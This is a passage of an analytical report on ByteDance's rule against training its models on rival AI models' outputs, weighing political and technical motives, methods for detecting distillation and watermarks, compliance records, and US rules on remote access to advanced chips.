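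Washington did treat distillation as an offence, and ByteDance was unusually exposed to sanctions. These facts gave the company a motive for the rule, but they do not show that it acted on that motive. None of the accounts quotes Zhang or any other manager mentioning TikTok in connection with distillation.

Luo Yihang's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight and said that Zhang's unnamed long-term goals meant developing frontier intelligence. This contradicts The Information less than it seems to, because The Information called TikTok one reason, which could be a minor one alongside a bigger one. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won’t rely on AI distillation* (Sunil, 2026) summarised the claim as "partly influenced". Luo's sources were also talking specifically about TikTok, and ByteDance could have stopped worrying about the app while still fearing for its supply of chips.

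According to Luo, Seed's researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models, partly because using closed American ones might worsen geopolitical tensions. This suggests that someone had already raised a political objection.

Both groups of sources had reasons to slant their accounts. Insiders who defend the rule would rather work for a company with scientific convictions than for one that fears the US Treasury. Employees who wanted to distill may find it easier to believe that the company overruled them out of political caution than because their case was weak.

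### Liang Rubo's denial

Liang, the chief executive, rejected the political explanation at a company-wide meeting on 6 August, the day after The Information's report. *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (National Business Daily, 2026) quotes him in Chinese. He said an outside report had claimed that ByteDance insisted on developing its own models because of external pressure, and he called this a wild guess. The real reason, he said, was that "we want the team to delay gratification and lay a solid technical foundation", which he considered crucial to achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

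This is the only denial from a named executive, and it is broad enough to cover sanctions and chips as well as TikTok. But Liang denied that pressure was the reason, while The Information had called it one of several reasons. He would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true, because Beijing was publicly defending distillation as a neutral technique at the time, and a Chinese chief executive could not comfortably tell staff that the company had given it up to please Washington. 胡说成理 also leaves readers to decide how much to discount the company's word.

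*这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？* (银杏科技, 2026) offers some support for Liang. Zhang has talked about delayed gratification for ten years and named it as his foremost trait in a 2016 interview, so he clearly didn't invent the phrase to cover up a decision about sanctions. But it is vague enough to justify almost any sacrifice. 银杏科技 applies it to ByteDance's persistence with TikTok under foreign pressure, and protecting TikTok would also count as giving up a quick gain for something more valuable later.

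### Zhu Wenjia's technical reasons

Zhu's speech on 3 December is better evidence than Liang's denial because it describes specific mechanisms that outsiders can examine. He considered the loss of feedback during development the most important mechanism. Seed has to choose between pretraining recipes, such as different data mixtures or model designs, and needs to know which one produces a better finished model.

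A simple formula shows how distilled data gets in the way. Let $B$ be the test score a model would reach using only Seed's own post-training data, $T$ the teacher's score, and $\lambda$ the share of the gap between them that distillation closes. The finished model then scores

$$F = B + \lambda(T - B)$$

Suppose two pretraining recipes produce models that score 60 and 64 without distillation. If the teacher scores 80 and distillation closes 90% of each model's gap to the teacher, the finished models score 78 and 78.4. Both are much better, but the difference between the recipes has shrunk from 4 points to 0.4.

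Scores also vary by chance between training runs. If the standard deviation is one point, a single run of each recipe shows a 4-point difference fairly clearly, at 2.8 standard errors. To see a 0.4-point difference at even two standard errors, Seed would need about 50 runs of each recipe, which nobody could afford at full scale. The team could therefore release a strong model without learning that it had chosen the worse recipe, then repeat the mistake in a much larger and more expensive one.

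Seed has other ways to judge pretraining. It can test a model before post-training or measure how well it predicts unseen text. In the speech that 王 reproduced, Zhu mentioned that the pretraining loss of Seed's internal models had fallen fairly quickly this year, so the team evidently tracks that measure. But a model that predicts text well may still do badly at long programming tasks after post-training. Distillation makes performance after post-training, the most relevant test, less informative, though Seed can still use the other measures.

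Zhu also argued that distilled data teaches a team very little about method. In 邓 and 张's summary, Seed would not know how the teacher model's developer had constructed the data. Claude's answer to a programming problem does not show which practice problems Anthropic used, how it rewarded successful attempts or which ideas it tried and abandoned. A company that only knows how to collect answers therefore has to collect more whenever Anthropic teaches Claude a new skill.

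Zhu's remaining reason was that distillation will lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read. A teacher model could compute 17 × 6 in latent space, passing long lists of numbers from one internal calculation to the next, and output only "102". The student model could then copy the answer but not the intermediate steps.

Developers have a good reason to move in this direction, because written reasoning carries little information per step. Seed's own Seed-OSS models have a vocabulary of 155,000 tokens (VentureBeat, 2025), so each token conveys at most about 17 bits, while a model's internal state at each step contains thousands of numbers. Zhu's prediction also came from a team that was working on the technique before the rule became news. In October 2025, Seed released Ouro, a set of small models that pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token.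 Later that year it developed Recycler, which feeds internal states back into the model to reduce what is lost when it reasons in words.

It is still his weakest argument against distilling now. A company that is behind has a reason to use a shortcut before it closes. The argument is also weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can record its internal states and train a student to imitate them. The loss of feedback applies equally to open and closed teachers, so it explains much better why Seed banned both.

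### What Seed-OSS adds

Seed had shown a similar concern in August 2025, when it released Seed-OSS base models with and without synthetic instruction data. According to VentureBeat, the version with synthetic data scored higher on most standard tests, including 65.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The version without it scored higher on GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, and researchers could use it as a neutral baseline for studying post-training.

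Zhu described the same problem in reverse. Distilled data in post-training makes it harder to see what pretraining contributed, just as instruction data in pretraining makes it harder to see what post-training contributes. Seed trained and published a second model for this reason months before OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 accusations, so ByteDance didn't invent the concern in response to them.

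ByteDance Seed lists large-scale synthetic data among its pretraining research topics, as a way around the limited supply of natural text, so it was not avoiding model-written data in general. Seed-OSS shows that the team cared about clean experiments, but not whether it objected to learning from competitors.

### Why ByteDance made the rule in 2023

Supporters of the technical explanation often rely on the rule's date. The Next Web reasons that a 2023 policy cannot have been designed to avoid sanctions that nobody threatened until 2026, so ByteDance had either unusual foresight or a genuine research position. Semafor repeats a similar point from Pekingnology about American retaliation.

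The date rules out Bessent's threat as a cause, but American pressure on ByteDance began much earlier. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok. Osawa and Zhang's *In TikTok Saga, ByteDance CEO Confronts His Blind Spot* describes Zhang Yiming's shock that August when new Chinese rules threatened his plan to save the app from an American ban. He would have remembered being caught between the two governments. In March 2023 the Biden administration demanded that TikTok's Chinese owners sell their stakes or risk a ban, and a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive for about five hours. ByteDance introduced its checks on the use of GPT the following month.

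The Next Web also overlooks a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's terms already forbade this use, and a company that broke them could lose its access, as ByteDance did that December. ByteDance could have responded to this pressure from an American supplier without any foresight or theory of how to do research. This explanation also fits the first ban, which covered only GPT.

ByteDance also had practical reasons for the rule. It was paying annotators for their own work, and any who copied from GPT were charging it for text a machine had written. Chinese rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 required developers to use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. According to The Verge, ByteDance gave the order to stop using GPT text around the time Chinese regulators approved Doubao. No source connects the order to the approval, but the approval process is at least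 as plausible a cause as fear of the US government.

The date of the first ban is also a problem for Zhu's account. In April 2023, no leading developer yet sold a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, so the declining value of such reasoning can't have been a motive. The worry about feedback could have existed then, but The Verge's documents show staff discussing how to hide their use of GPT, not how to evaluate pretraining. Compliance was most likely the main reason for the first ban, with politics a lesser one.

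### Why Zhang reaffirmed it in July 2026

TikTok was in difficulty in Washington at nearly every point when ByteDance made a decision about distillation.

| Date | ByteDance's decision | TikTok's position in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Checks on GPT use | Biden administration demanding a sale |
| Early 2025 | Management rejects distilling closed American models | Sale-or-ban law in force since 19 January |
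| Around the end of 2025 | Management refuses again | ByteDance completing the joint-venture deal |
| July 2026 | Zhang rejects distilling open-weight models too | Joint venture about six months old |

The most striking coincidence was in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 one day after the sale-or-ban law took effect, when TikTok's survival in the United States depended on President Trump not enforcing the law. It would have been a very bad time for American journalists to discover that ByteDance was again training on OpenAI's answers. But TikTok was under some threat for most of the period from 2020 to January 2026, so a decision at almost any time would have coincided with a crisis.

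July 2026 is therefore the most informative case, because Zhang broadened the rule after the TikTok deal had closed. If fear for TikTok had been the main reason for the rule, he would probably have relaxed it a little, and the open-weight proposal gave him an easy way to do so.

胡说成理 bases its main objection to the TikTok theory on that proposal. The commentary argues that distilling Kimi K3 on ByteDance's own servers carried zero risk, so ByteDance would have had no reason to forbid it if the rule were designed to avoid risk.

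American pressure deserves some weight as an explanation for the rule. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it with Claude Fable's outputs, and a few hours later Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and an Entity List designation. LatePost dates the Seed meeting to about 23 July. If ByteDance had trained a model on K3, anyone in Washington who believed Kratsios could have accused ByteDance of copying Claude indirectly. K3 was probably the most politically dangerous open-weight model to learn from that week. A broad ban is also easier to enforce, because permitted answers are hard to separate from the rest once they are in the same training folder.

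Even so, the rule's breadth is evidence for a technical motive. In late June, after Anthropic had accused it, Alibaba said through the media that it did not train its models on the outputs of proprietary ones and that it complied with intellectual property law, according to 胡说成理. A company mainly concerned with American accusations would probably make a public promise like this, limited to the models that American companies were complaining about. ByteDance's rule forbade more than it needed to answer such accusations, and the company did not announce it.

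The way ByteDance enforces the rule also suggests that American pressure is not the whole explanation. 吕 (2026), in *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会*, reports for the business outlet Yicai that Seed monitored API traffic and also tightened its filtering of data from open-source models. American officials could not see that filtering and had not asked for it.

ByteDance also prefers to build things itself in cases that American pressure doesn't explain. Zhu said that it has not invested in any company developing general-purpose models, because it wants to concentrate its resources on Seed's own. In early 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research whose members have no performance reviews. These decisions would do little to reduce American pressure, but they fit a founder who is willing to wait for results.

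A commercial motive is also possible. ByteDance keeps almost all its language models proprietary, as 杨 noted, so it benefits if the industry comes to see copying a competitor's outputs as unacceptable. However, Zhang is not reported to have made that argument, and a private ban would do little to spread the norm.

The main motive in July was probably technical. That week's threats would have made the refusal easier to defend inside the company, but Zhang would likely have reached the same decision without them. This is uncertain mainly because Zhu gave the detailed explanation more than four months later, and outsiders have only a few sentences of what Zhang told Seed.

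### Why it became public in August

ByteDance does not appear to have chosen when the rule became public. Employees told The Information about the meeting, and the first report said that the company's language models were behind and that TikTok was one reason for the rule. ByteDance is unlikely to have volunteered either detail.

The Chinese coverage looks more managed. A repost of The Paper's story appeared at 13:28 on 6 August, and 罗's nearly identical report followed at 13:54. Yicai had Liang's denial by 16:27 and National Business Daily by 18:34. The Paper's version doesn't mention TikTok or the United States and attributes the rule to long-term thinking. Someone at ByteDance seems to have wanted the story, if it was going to circulate, to present a better motive for the rule.

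ByteDance's founder, Zhang, spoke about two weeks before its chief executive, Liang. 银杏科技 found it unusual for the two to stress the same point at almost the same time, but only the news coverage made their remarks look simultaneous. The timing is better evidence of a coordinated response to the leak than of a planned announcement.

That response was useful to ByteDance even if nobody there was thinking about Washington. Liang told staff the same day that the gap with leading foreign models had widened. Attributing a lag to principle is more flattering than attributing it to having weaker engineers than Moonshot, especially when a company is trying to keep its researchers. 胡说成理 reports that some people in the industry dismissed Zhang's stance as image-building for similar reasons.

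ByteDance does not seem to have been seeking credit from American officials. An English statement from a named executive would have served that purpose better than anonymous briefings to Chinese newspapers, and Liang would have had little reason to deny so bluntly that outside pressure mattered. The company itself first published its reasons in December, in Chinese, after Zhu had presented them at a scholarship ceremony for young researchers. By then it had more to gain from advertising its refusal to distill, because the September advisory had named six of its competitors. Zhu gave only technical reasons and spoke to researchers Seed would like to hire.

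## How the rule could protect ByteDance from accusation or listing

ByteDance's no-distillation rule could make an American accusation less likely, mainly by stopping Seed's researchers from collecting answers from Claude or GPT for training. If they follow it, Anthropic and OpenAI will have no such collection to find. A written policy and good logs help much less, because they matter only once somebody has accused the company, and officials would then have to trust ByteDance's own files. No American agency is known to have given ByteDance credit for the rule or offered to, so its protective value is an inference from how accusers find distillers and how officials list companies.

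### From obedience to an empty file

Anthropic finds distillers by looking for groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar prompts. Researchers who obey the rule have no reason to open such accounts, so Anthropic has no payment details or network addresses to trace to ByteDance, and no burst of traffic to compare with Seed's release schedule. US officials have relied heavily on American companies for this kind of evidence. Without it, they would struggle to find the "specific and articulable facts" they need to put ByteDance on the Entity List for distillation. The Treasury can impose financial sanctions under a looser standard, but it still needs some reason to believe that ByteDance distilled a rival's model.

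This protection depends entirely on whether a company's researchers distill rivals' models. A company that never did so would be just as hard to accuse even if it had no policy against it. Having a policy that researchers ignored would leave a company as exposed as Moonshot.

Banning open-weight teachers adds nothing to this part of the defence, because neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would see any traffic if Seed ran Kimi K3 on its own servers. The ban protects ByteDance instead by keeping K3's traits out of Seed's models, where outsiders might recognise them.

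Even if everyone at ByteDance obeyed the rule, American companies' logs would still contain queries from ByteDance. Seed's engineers may query competitors' models to compare them with their own, and programmers elsewhere in the company may use Claude to write software. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using Claude at all, so any such use of Claude breaks Anthropic's rules even if nobody trains on the answers. Until November 2025, the international version of Trae, ByteDance's coding tool, also let its users choose Claude models. ByteDance therefore passed along many of Claude's answers to programming problems, which are the kind of data a distiller would want. If Anthropic asked what happened to those answers, ByteDance would need records showing that they stayed out of Seed's training data.

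ByteDance also rents out computing through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Anthropic uses network addresses to attribute distillation campaigns, and a Volcano Engine customer could run a campaign from an address that belongs to ByteDance. The rule wouldn't prevent this because it covers only Seed's researchers. Anthropic would probably look for other evidence before naming a company, but it could plausibly blame ByteDance for a customer's campaign by mistake.

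### Annotators and suppliers

Even a few annotators who break the rule could collect many of Claude's answers. Suppose that Seed and its suppliers employ 2,000 annotators, and that 1% of them each paste in 50 of Claude's answers a day instead of writing their own. Over 250 working days, those 20 people would add 250,000 answers to the training data, compared with the about 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

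Anthropic would be unlikely to notice these annotators, since they would use separate personal accounts and have no common schedule. A supplier that automated the work would be easier to catch. Anthropic might trace the traffic to the supplier and then ask who had bought the data. ByteDance could then be accused over requests that nobody at the company had sent or known about.

Paperwork could make a legal difference in that case. The 2023 American law on trade-secret theft applies to companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a theft. A contract forbidding the supplier to use rivals' models, together with records of ByteDance's checks on the data, would be good evidence that ByteDance did not know. A company can be put on the Entity List without having known, so the same documents would help less with the committee that runs the list.

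### AI text in an ordinary web crawl

Seed could also acquire rivals' outputs without any person breaking the rule, because people post AI-written text online. Take a crawl of 15 trillion tokens and assume that AI models wrote 0.1% of it, which is probably low for a crawl made in 2026. The crawl then contains

$$15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.001 = 15 \text{ billion}$$

AI-written tokens. For comparison, Anthropic's February post alleged about 16 million exchanges. If Claude's replies averaged 2,000 tokens, those exchanges come to

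$$16 \times 10^{6} \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion}$$

An innocent crawl would therefore contain almost half as many AI-written tokens as three companies allegedly took from Claude. The amounts would be equal if about 0.21% of the crawl were AI-written, and at 1% the crawl would contain nearly five times as much as the alleged campaigns. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges comes to 0.3 billion tokens on the same assumption, a fiftieth of what the crawl would contain at 0.1%.

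Distilled tokens are more useful, however, than the model-written tokens in a crawl. Those in the crawl come from many models and include a lot of marketing copy and homework, while a distiller chooses its prompts to get worked solutions in subjects where its model is weak. The distiller also uses these solutions in post-training, where they might make up a third of a 100-billion-token dataset instead of a thousandth of a crawl. Accidental contamination could plausibly teach Doubao to call itself ChatGPT occasionally, but it would be a poor way to acquire Claude's skill at long programming tasks.

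Traces of a rival's model in Seed's output would therefore not prove that anyone broke the rule. A careless promise that the training data contains no outputs from rivals' models could also hurt ByteDance later.

### What Doubao's answers look like

When ByteDance's rule became news, The Next Web observed that detecting distillation depends largely on usage patterns rather than anything visible in the finished model. Researchers have been trying to detect it from the model itself. Their tests could support an accusation against ByteDance without any usage logs, or perhaps help the company answer one.

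The earliest test to include Doubao gave it a good result. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used jailbreaking prompts to ask each model who had built it, and counted the answers in which it claimed a false identity, such as being Claude. They also gave the models the same questions as GPT-4o and had an AI judge score how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. Doubao-Pro-32k gave almost no suspicious answers about its identity, and its answers resembled GPT-4o's less than those of most other models did.

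*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks. An AI judge again scored the wording. The researchers also compared how the models used software tools, concentrating on optional steps. For example, every model must call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some look up the reservation again first. Two models that share many such habits may have learned them from the same source.

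The table shows one model per company in each comparison, except that Yang and colleagues ran Doubao 1.6 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Company | Likeness to GPT-4o, out of 5 (Lee and colleagues) | Likeness to Claude in wording, out of 5 (Yang and colleagues) | Likeness to Claude in tool use (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 3.72 | 2.80–2.88 | 75–78% |
| Moonshot | – | 3.65 | 83% |
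| Zhipu | 4.05 | 3.42 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 4.10 | 3.19 | 78% |
| Alibaba | 4.17 | 2.40 | 76% |
| OpenAI | 4.24 | 2.70 | 76% |
| Anthropic | 3.74 | 3.85 | 83% |

Doubao resembled GPT-4o about as much as Claude did, and it resembled Claude about as much as GPT-5 did, so it looked like a model from an unrelated company. Moonshot's Kimi K2 resembled Claude much more closely, and in tool use it was as similar to Claude as one of Anthropic's own models was.

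These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't clear ByteDance, because the identity test is easy to pass. Microsoft openly trained its Phi-4 model on GPT's outputs, yet Phi-4 did not get the most suspicious score, apparently because Microsoft had cleaned up what the model learned about itself. Ordinary post-training has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made false identity claims at a rate of 0.211, while the version trained to follow instructions made none. Doubao-Pro-32k had also been through post-training, so it would probably have scored near zero even if its developers had used GPT.

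There is some reason to think they had, because ByteDance's spokesperson admitted in 2023 that the company had used GPT-generated data early on and later removed it. Either the removal worked or the test cannot detect such early use.

Timing weakens the comparison with Claude, because Doubao 1.6 first came out in June 2025, about three months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at that point could only have learned from earlier Claude models. The two papers also share authors, so their agreement is not fully independent. Neither covers Seed 2.0 or its successors, the models ByteDance would most need to defend now.

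### When a model writes like its rival

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared word sequences alone were an unreliable way to tell which model another was distilled from. Grammatical patterns, such as a habit of putting two adjectives before a noun, were a better indication.

Newer methods can identify styles very accurately, but their results depend on which candidate models the tester includes. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. It matched 85.2% of the texts written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. The paper does not assume that either model was distilled from another. This caution is right, because a classifier with three options has to choose one of them even for a model that was not distilled from any other.

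In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked leading AI models to name the author of each text without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, although the three-way classifier had mostly matched Kimi K2.6 to Claude.

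By contrast, Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. The same happened with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. These attributions could have been mistakes, since a detector that does not recognise a new model tends to name a famous one, so Desai and colleagues examined the reasons the detectors gave. For most open-weight models wrongly attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. For K3 and GLM-5.3 they cited many, including Claude's dry wit, and much more often than for earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

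The detectors attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, which fits Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. This one match makes it more believable that K3 learned from Claude, though style cannot show how much it learned or how Moonshot got Claude's answers.

K3's resemblance to Claude also makes the ban on open-weight teachers look sensible. If Seed had trained on K3's outputs in the summer of 2026, its next model would probably have picked up some of Claude's manner. An American official could then have pointed to the resemblance, and ByteDance would have had to explain that it had distilled only K3.

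The same research should worry a company that obeys the rule, because the three detectors often misidentified texts from outside the biggest laboratories. They correctly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at least 97% of the time. For the other eight companies, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of about 35% of texts, Opus 5.5 about 20% and Argon about 12%. Somebody who showed Claude a Doubao text and asked which model wrote it could easily get the wrong answer and take it for evidence.

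### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to avoid false resemblances by comparing a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, the tester measures how well both versions predict the teacher's answers:

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{suspect}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token, so a high score means the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher's answers. Suppose its loss on Claude's answers fell from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while its loss on DeepSeek's fell from 1.10 to 1.00. Claude scores 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.10, and the gap of 0.20 suggests that Claude was the teacher. The suspect's final losses alone would be less informative, because some models' answers are easier for any model to predict.

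When the researchers knew that the real teacher was among the candidates, the method almost always identified it. It picked the right teacher for all 19 student models they had trained themselves and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one small experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher proved much harder. The researchers set a threshold for the gap that was correct in 85.5% of the cases involving their own models. Applied unchanged to the public models, it was correct in 53.6%, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they recalibrated the threshold on similar models. In another check, they removed the real teacher from the candidates and used a threshold set without that teacher's students. The method then wrongly identified one of the remaining candidates as the teacher in 5 of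 19 cases.

That last error is a particular danger for ByteDance. The rule allows self-distillation, so the real teacher of a Seed model may be another Seed model that outsiders have never seen. A tester who compared the student model only with Claude, GPT and DeepSeek might wrongly identify the closest match as its teacher.

The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token, which ByteDance does not have to reveal for its proprietary models. But ByteDance has published the parameters of Seed-OSS, including those of a base version trained without synthetic instruction data, which would make a good earlier version for comparison. Anyone could test whether the finished Seed-OSS learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning is public. Testing for Claude would be much less reliable because Anthropic conceals much of Claude's reasoning. When the method had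 only final answers, it identified none of the seven public student models. Finding no sign of distillation in Seed-OSS would support ByteDance's account of 2025 but would not cover its current models.

### Watermarks and the limits of a clean result

Anthropic now has a more direct way to look for its own text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which the company published in August, announced a secret-key watermark for text written by future Claude models. Bessent made his claim about watermarks three weeks earlier, so he was probably not referring to this system.

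The watermark is of limited use against distillers. Anthropic says it is sparser in code, where there is often only one correct next word. Code is also what Chinese developers allegedly wanted most. The watermark contains no information about the user, so finding it in Seed's output would not reveal who had collected the text. For some older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, changing the sampling settings can make the watermark unreliable, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

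Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that in November most people still had no way to test for Claude's watermark. ByteDance therefore depends on Anthropic, its potential accuser. Anthropic has promised a detection service, which Seed could use to screen the data it buys, but only if Anthropic gives a Chinese company access.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, developed at Meta, for the trace that a teacher's watermark leaves in a student's text. The tester has the teacher answer questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. The tester then computes the direction in which a small separate model's parameters would move if it trained on each set of answers, and does the same for the suspect model's answers. After removing whatever ordinary models have in common, the tester ranks the 1,000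 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the suspect is innocent, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 student models they had distilled from one watermarked model on mathematics problems. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students under the easiest watermark setting and 45% under the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

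The test works this well only under certain conditions. Under the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark. The questions also have to match the subject the student model was trained on. When the testers asked models trained on mathematics about programming, detection under that setting fell to 4%, even with a looser false-alarm rate of 1%. Further training on clean data also weakened the signal. The largest student model had 8.2 billion parameters, far fewer than a flagship model.

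These conditions make the test better at convicting than at clearing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that Seed distilled Claude, and the test catches 45% of distillers with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A positive result would raise the official's estimate to about 99%. After a negative result it would still be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.55}{0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.999} \approx 12\%$$

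If Claude's answers made up only a small part of the data, a negative result would barely change the estimate. But a company whose only watermarked text came from the web faces little risk from this test, because such text would make up far less than 10% of its data.

Some methods need less data. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a student model picked up its teacher's characteristic way of answering school mathematics problems when such problems made up 5% of its 1,000 training examples. The student reproduced this fingerprint on 57 of 100 test questions, well above the threshold of 22, and never on unrelated control questions. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect accuracy for a test based on which specialised parts of a model become active, though it was tried on one teacher and small students. With methods this sensitive, a batch of bought data could make an honest company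 look guilty.

### What records could prove

If Anthropic accused ByteDance anyway, the company could produce in its defense the dated rule, the logs of requests its staff sent to outside models, and a list of where each training file came from. The date would be the easiest to establish, because The Verge described a written order against GPT data in December 2023. But the same article is also the best evidence that ByteDance staff evaded restrictions.

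The logs would be weaker evidence. They cover company accounts but not annotators' personal accounts, and ByteDance could have altered or left out entries. ByteDance might also have to rebut an accusation without seeing the details, which would make it hard to know which entries to produce. Anthropic publishes totals without account names, and the Treasury may rely on classified evidence.

ByteDance could remove some of the doubt by giving an outside firm a *hash* of each training file when ByteDance trains a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny edit changes it. An auditor could later confirm that ByteDance had not changed the files since. To check the files for stolen answers, the auditor could get hashes of the suspicious answers from Anthropic and look for matching passages, without either company showing the other its data. Rewritten answers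 would not match, and ByteDance could still hide a file it had never registered. Even so, these checks would be much stronger evidence than ByteDance's word. No outside audit of the rule is publicly known.

American compliance guidance also emphasises checking. The Treasury's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) says a good sanctions-compliance programme includes commitment from management, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to consider whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. ByteDance would do well on management's commitment, since its founder personally defended the rule to Seed, and it has some internal controls. It would do badly on independent testing, and it has published nothing that lets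 outsiders judge whether the rule works.

Neither document would give ByteDance a defence against being listed. Both help officials decide how severely to treat a company that has broken American law, and a good compliance programme can reduce a fine or persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. A listing is legally a preventive measure rather than a punishment, and the rules for adding a company to the Entity List or the Treasury's sanctions list give no comparable credit for such a programme.

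The nearest equivalent comes after listing, when a company asks to be removed. Commerce put the Canadian network-technology company Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for surveillance and censorship. It removed Sandvine in October, after the company changed its leadership and began leaving dozens of non-democratic countries. Commerce could observe these changes in conduct, and a new policy document alone would surely not have been enough.

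That route would be awkward for ByteDance, which says it never distilled Claude and so can't offer to stop, as Sandvine could. ByteDance could offer an audit instead, but it would have to let outsiders whom Washington trusted examine some of its most valuable data, and Beijing might object. Every department on the review committee would also have to find the results convincing.

Banks and business partners may be easier to persuade. They can do business without proof of ByteDance's innocence if they are confident enough that Washington will not freeze its assets before a loan is repaid or a contract ends. A lender could ask for the written rule, the results of any internal checks and a promise to report violations, then set the interest rate to reflect the remaining risk. The rule could help ByteDance in those negotiations even if no American official ever reads it. But a lender would also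 have to consider any other reasons Washington might have for acting against the company, which a rule about training data would not address.

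## American measures the rule does not affect

The American measure most likely to slow Seed is the remote-access rule, which the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026. It restricts how much advanced American computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries. It covers ByteDance because the company has its headquarters in Beijing, regardless of what Seed trains on. The restriction may affect Seed more than a team that distills, because Seed makes its own training data, which takes a great deal of computing. ByteDance also faces American complaints about TikTok, China's military and copyright, which its no-distillation rule does not address.

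### What the remote-access rule requires

American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips elsewhere. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, wrote in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and let engineers in Beijing train models on them.

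The new rule closes this gap by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. ByteDance therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it uses them to serve a company like ByteDance.

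Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the number of B200s that reaches the threshold is

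$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{2{,}250 \times 16} \approx 333$$

This is about 42 ordinary servers with eight chips each, far too few to train a frontier model. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. Suppose Seed wanted to train a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

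At 40% of their top speed, 333 B200s would need about nine and a half years. Seed could not avoid the threshold by renting 333 chips in each of thirty places and training one model across them, because the rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling.

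| | Computing for Chinese companies | Chips sent to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| When a licence is needed | Above 12 million TPP, if the supplier knows of the Chinese customer | For any advanced chips, whoever will use them |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with American headquarters, subject to regular reports |

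The second provision makes the first harder to evade. A supplier might not know, or claim not to know, that a Malaysian data centre has a Chinese customer, but it would now need a licence to ship the chips there anyway. Days before the announcement, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) relayed a report that the list would also include Norway and South Africa. The final rule leaves both out, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries later.

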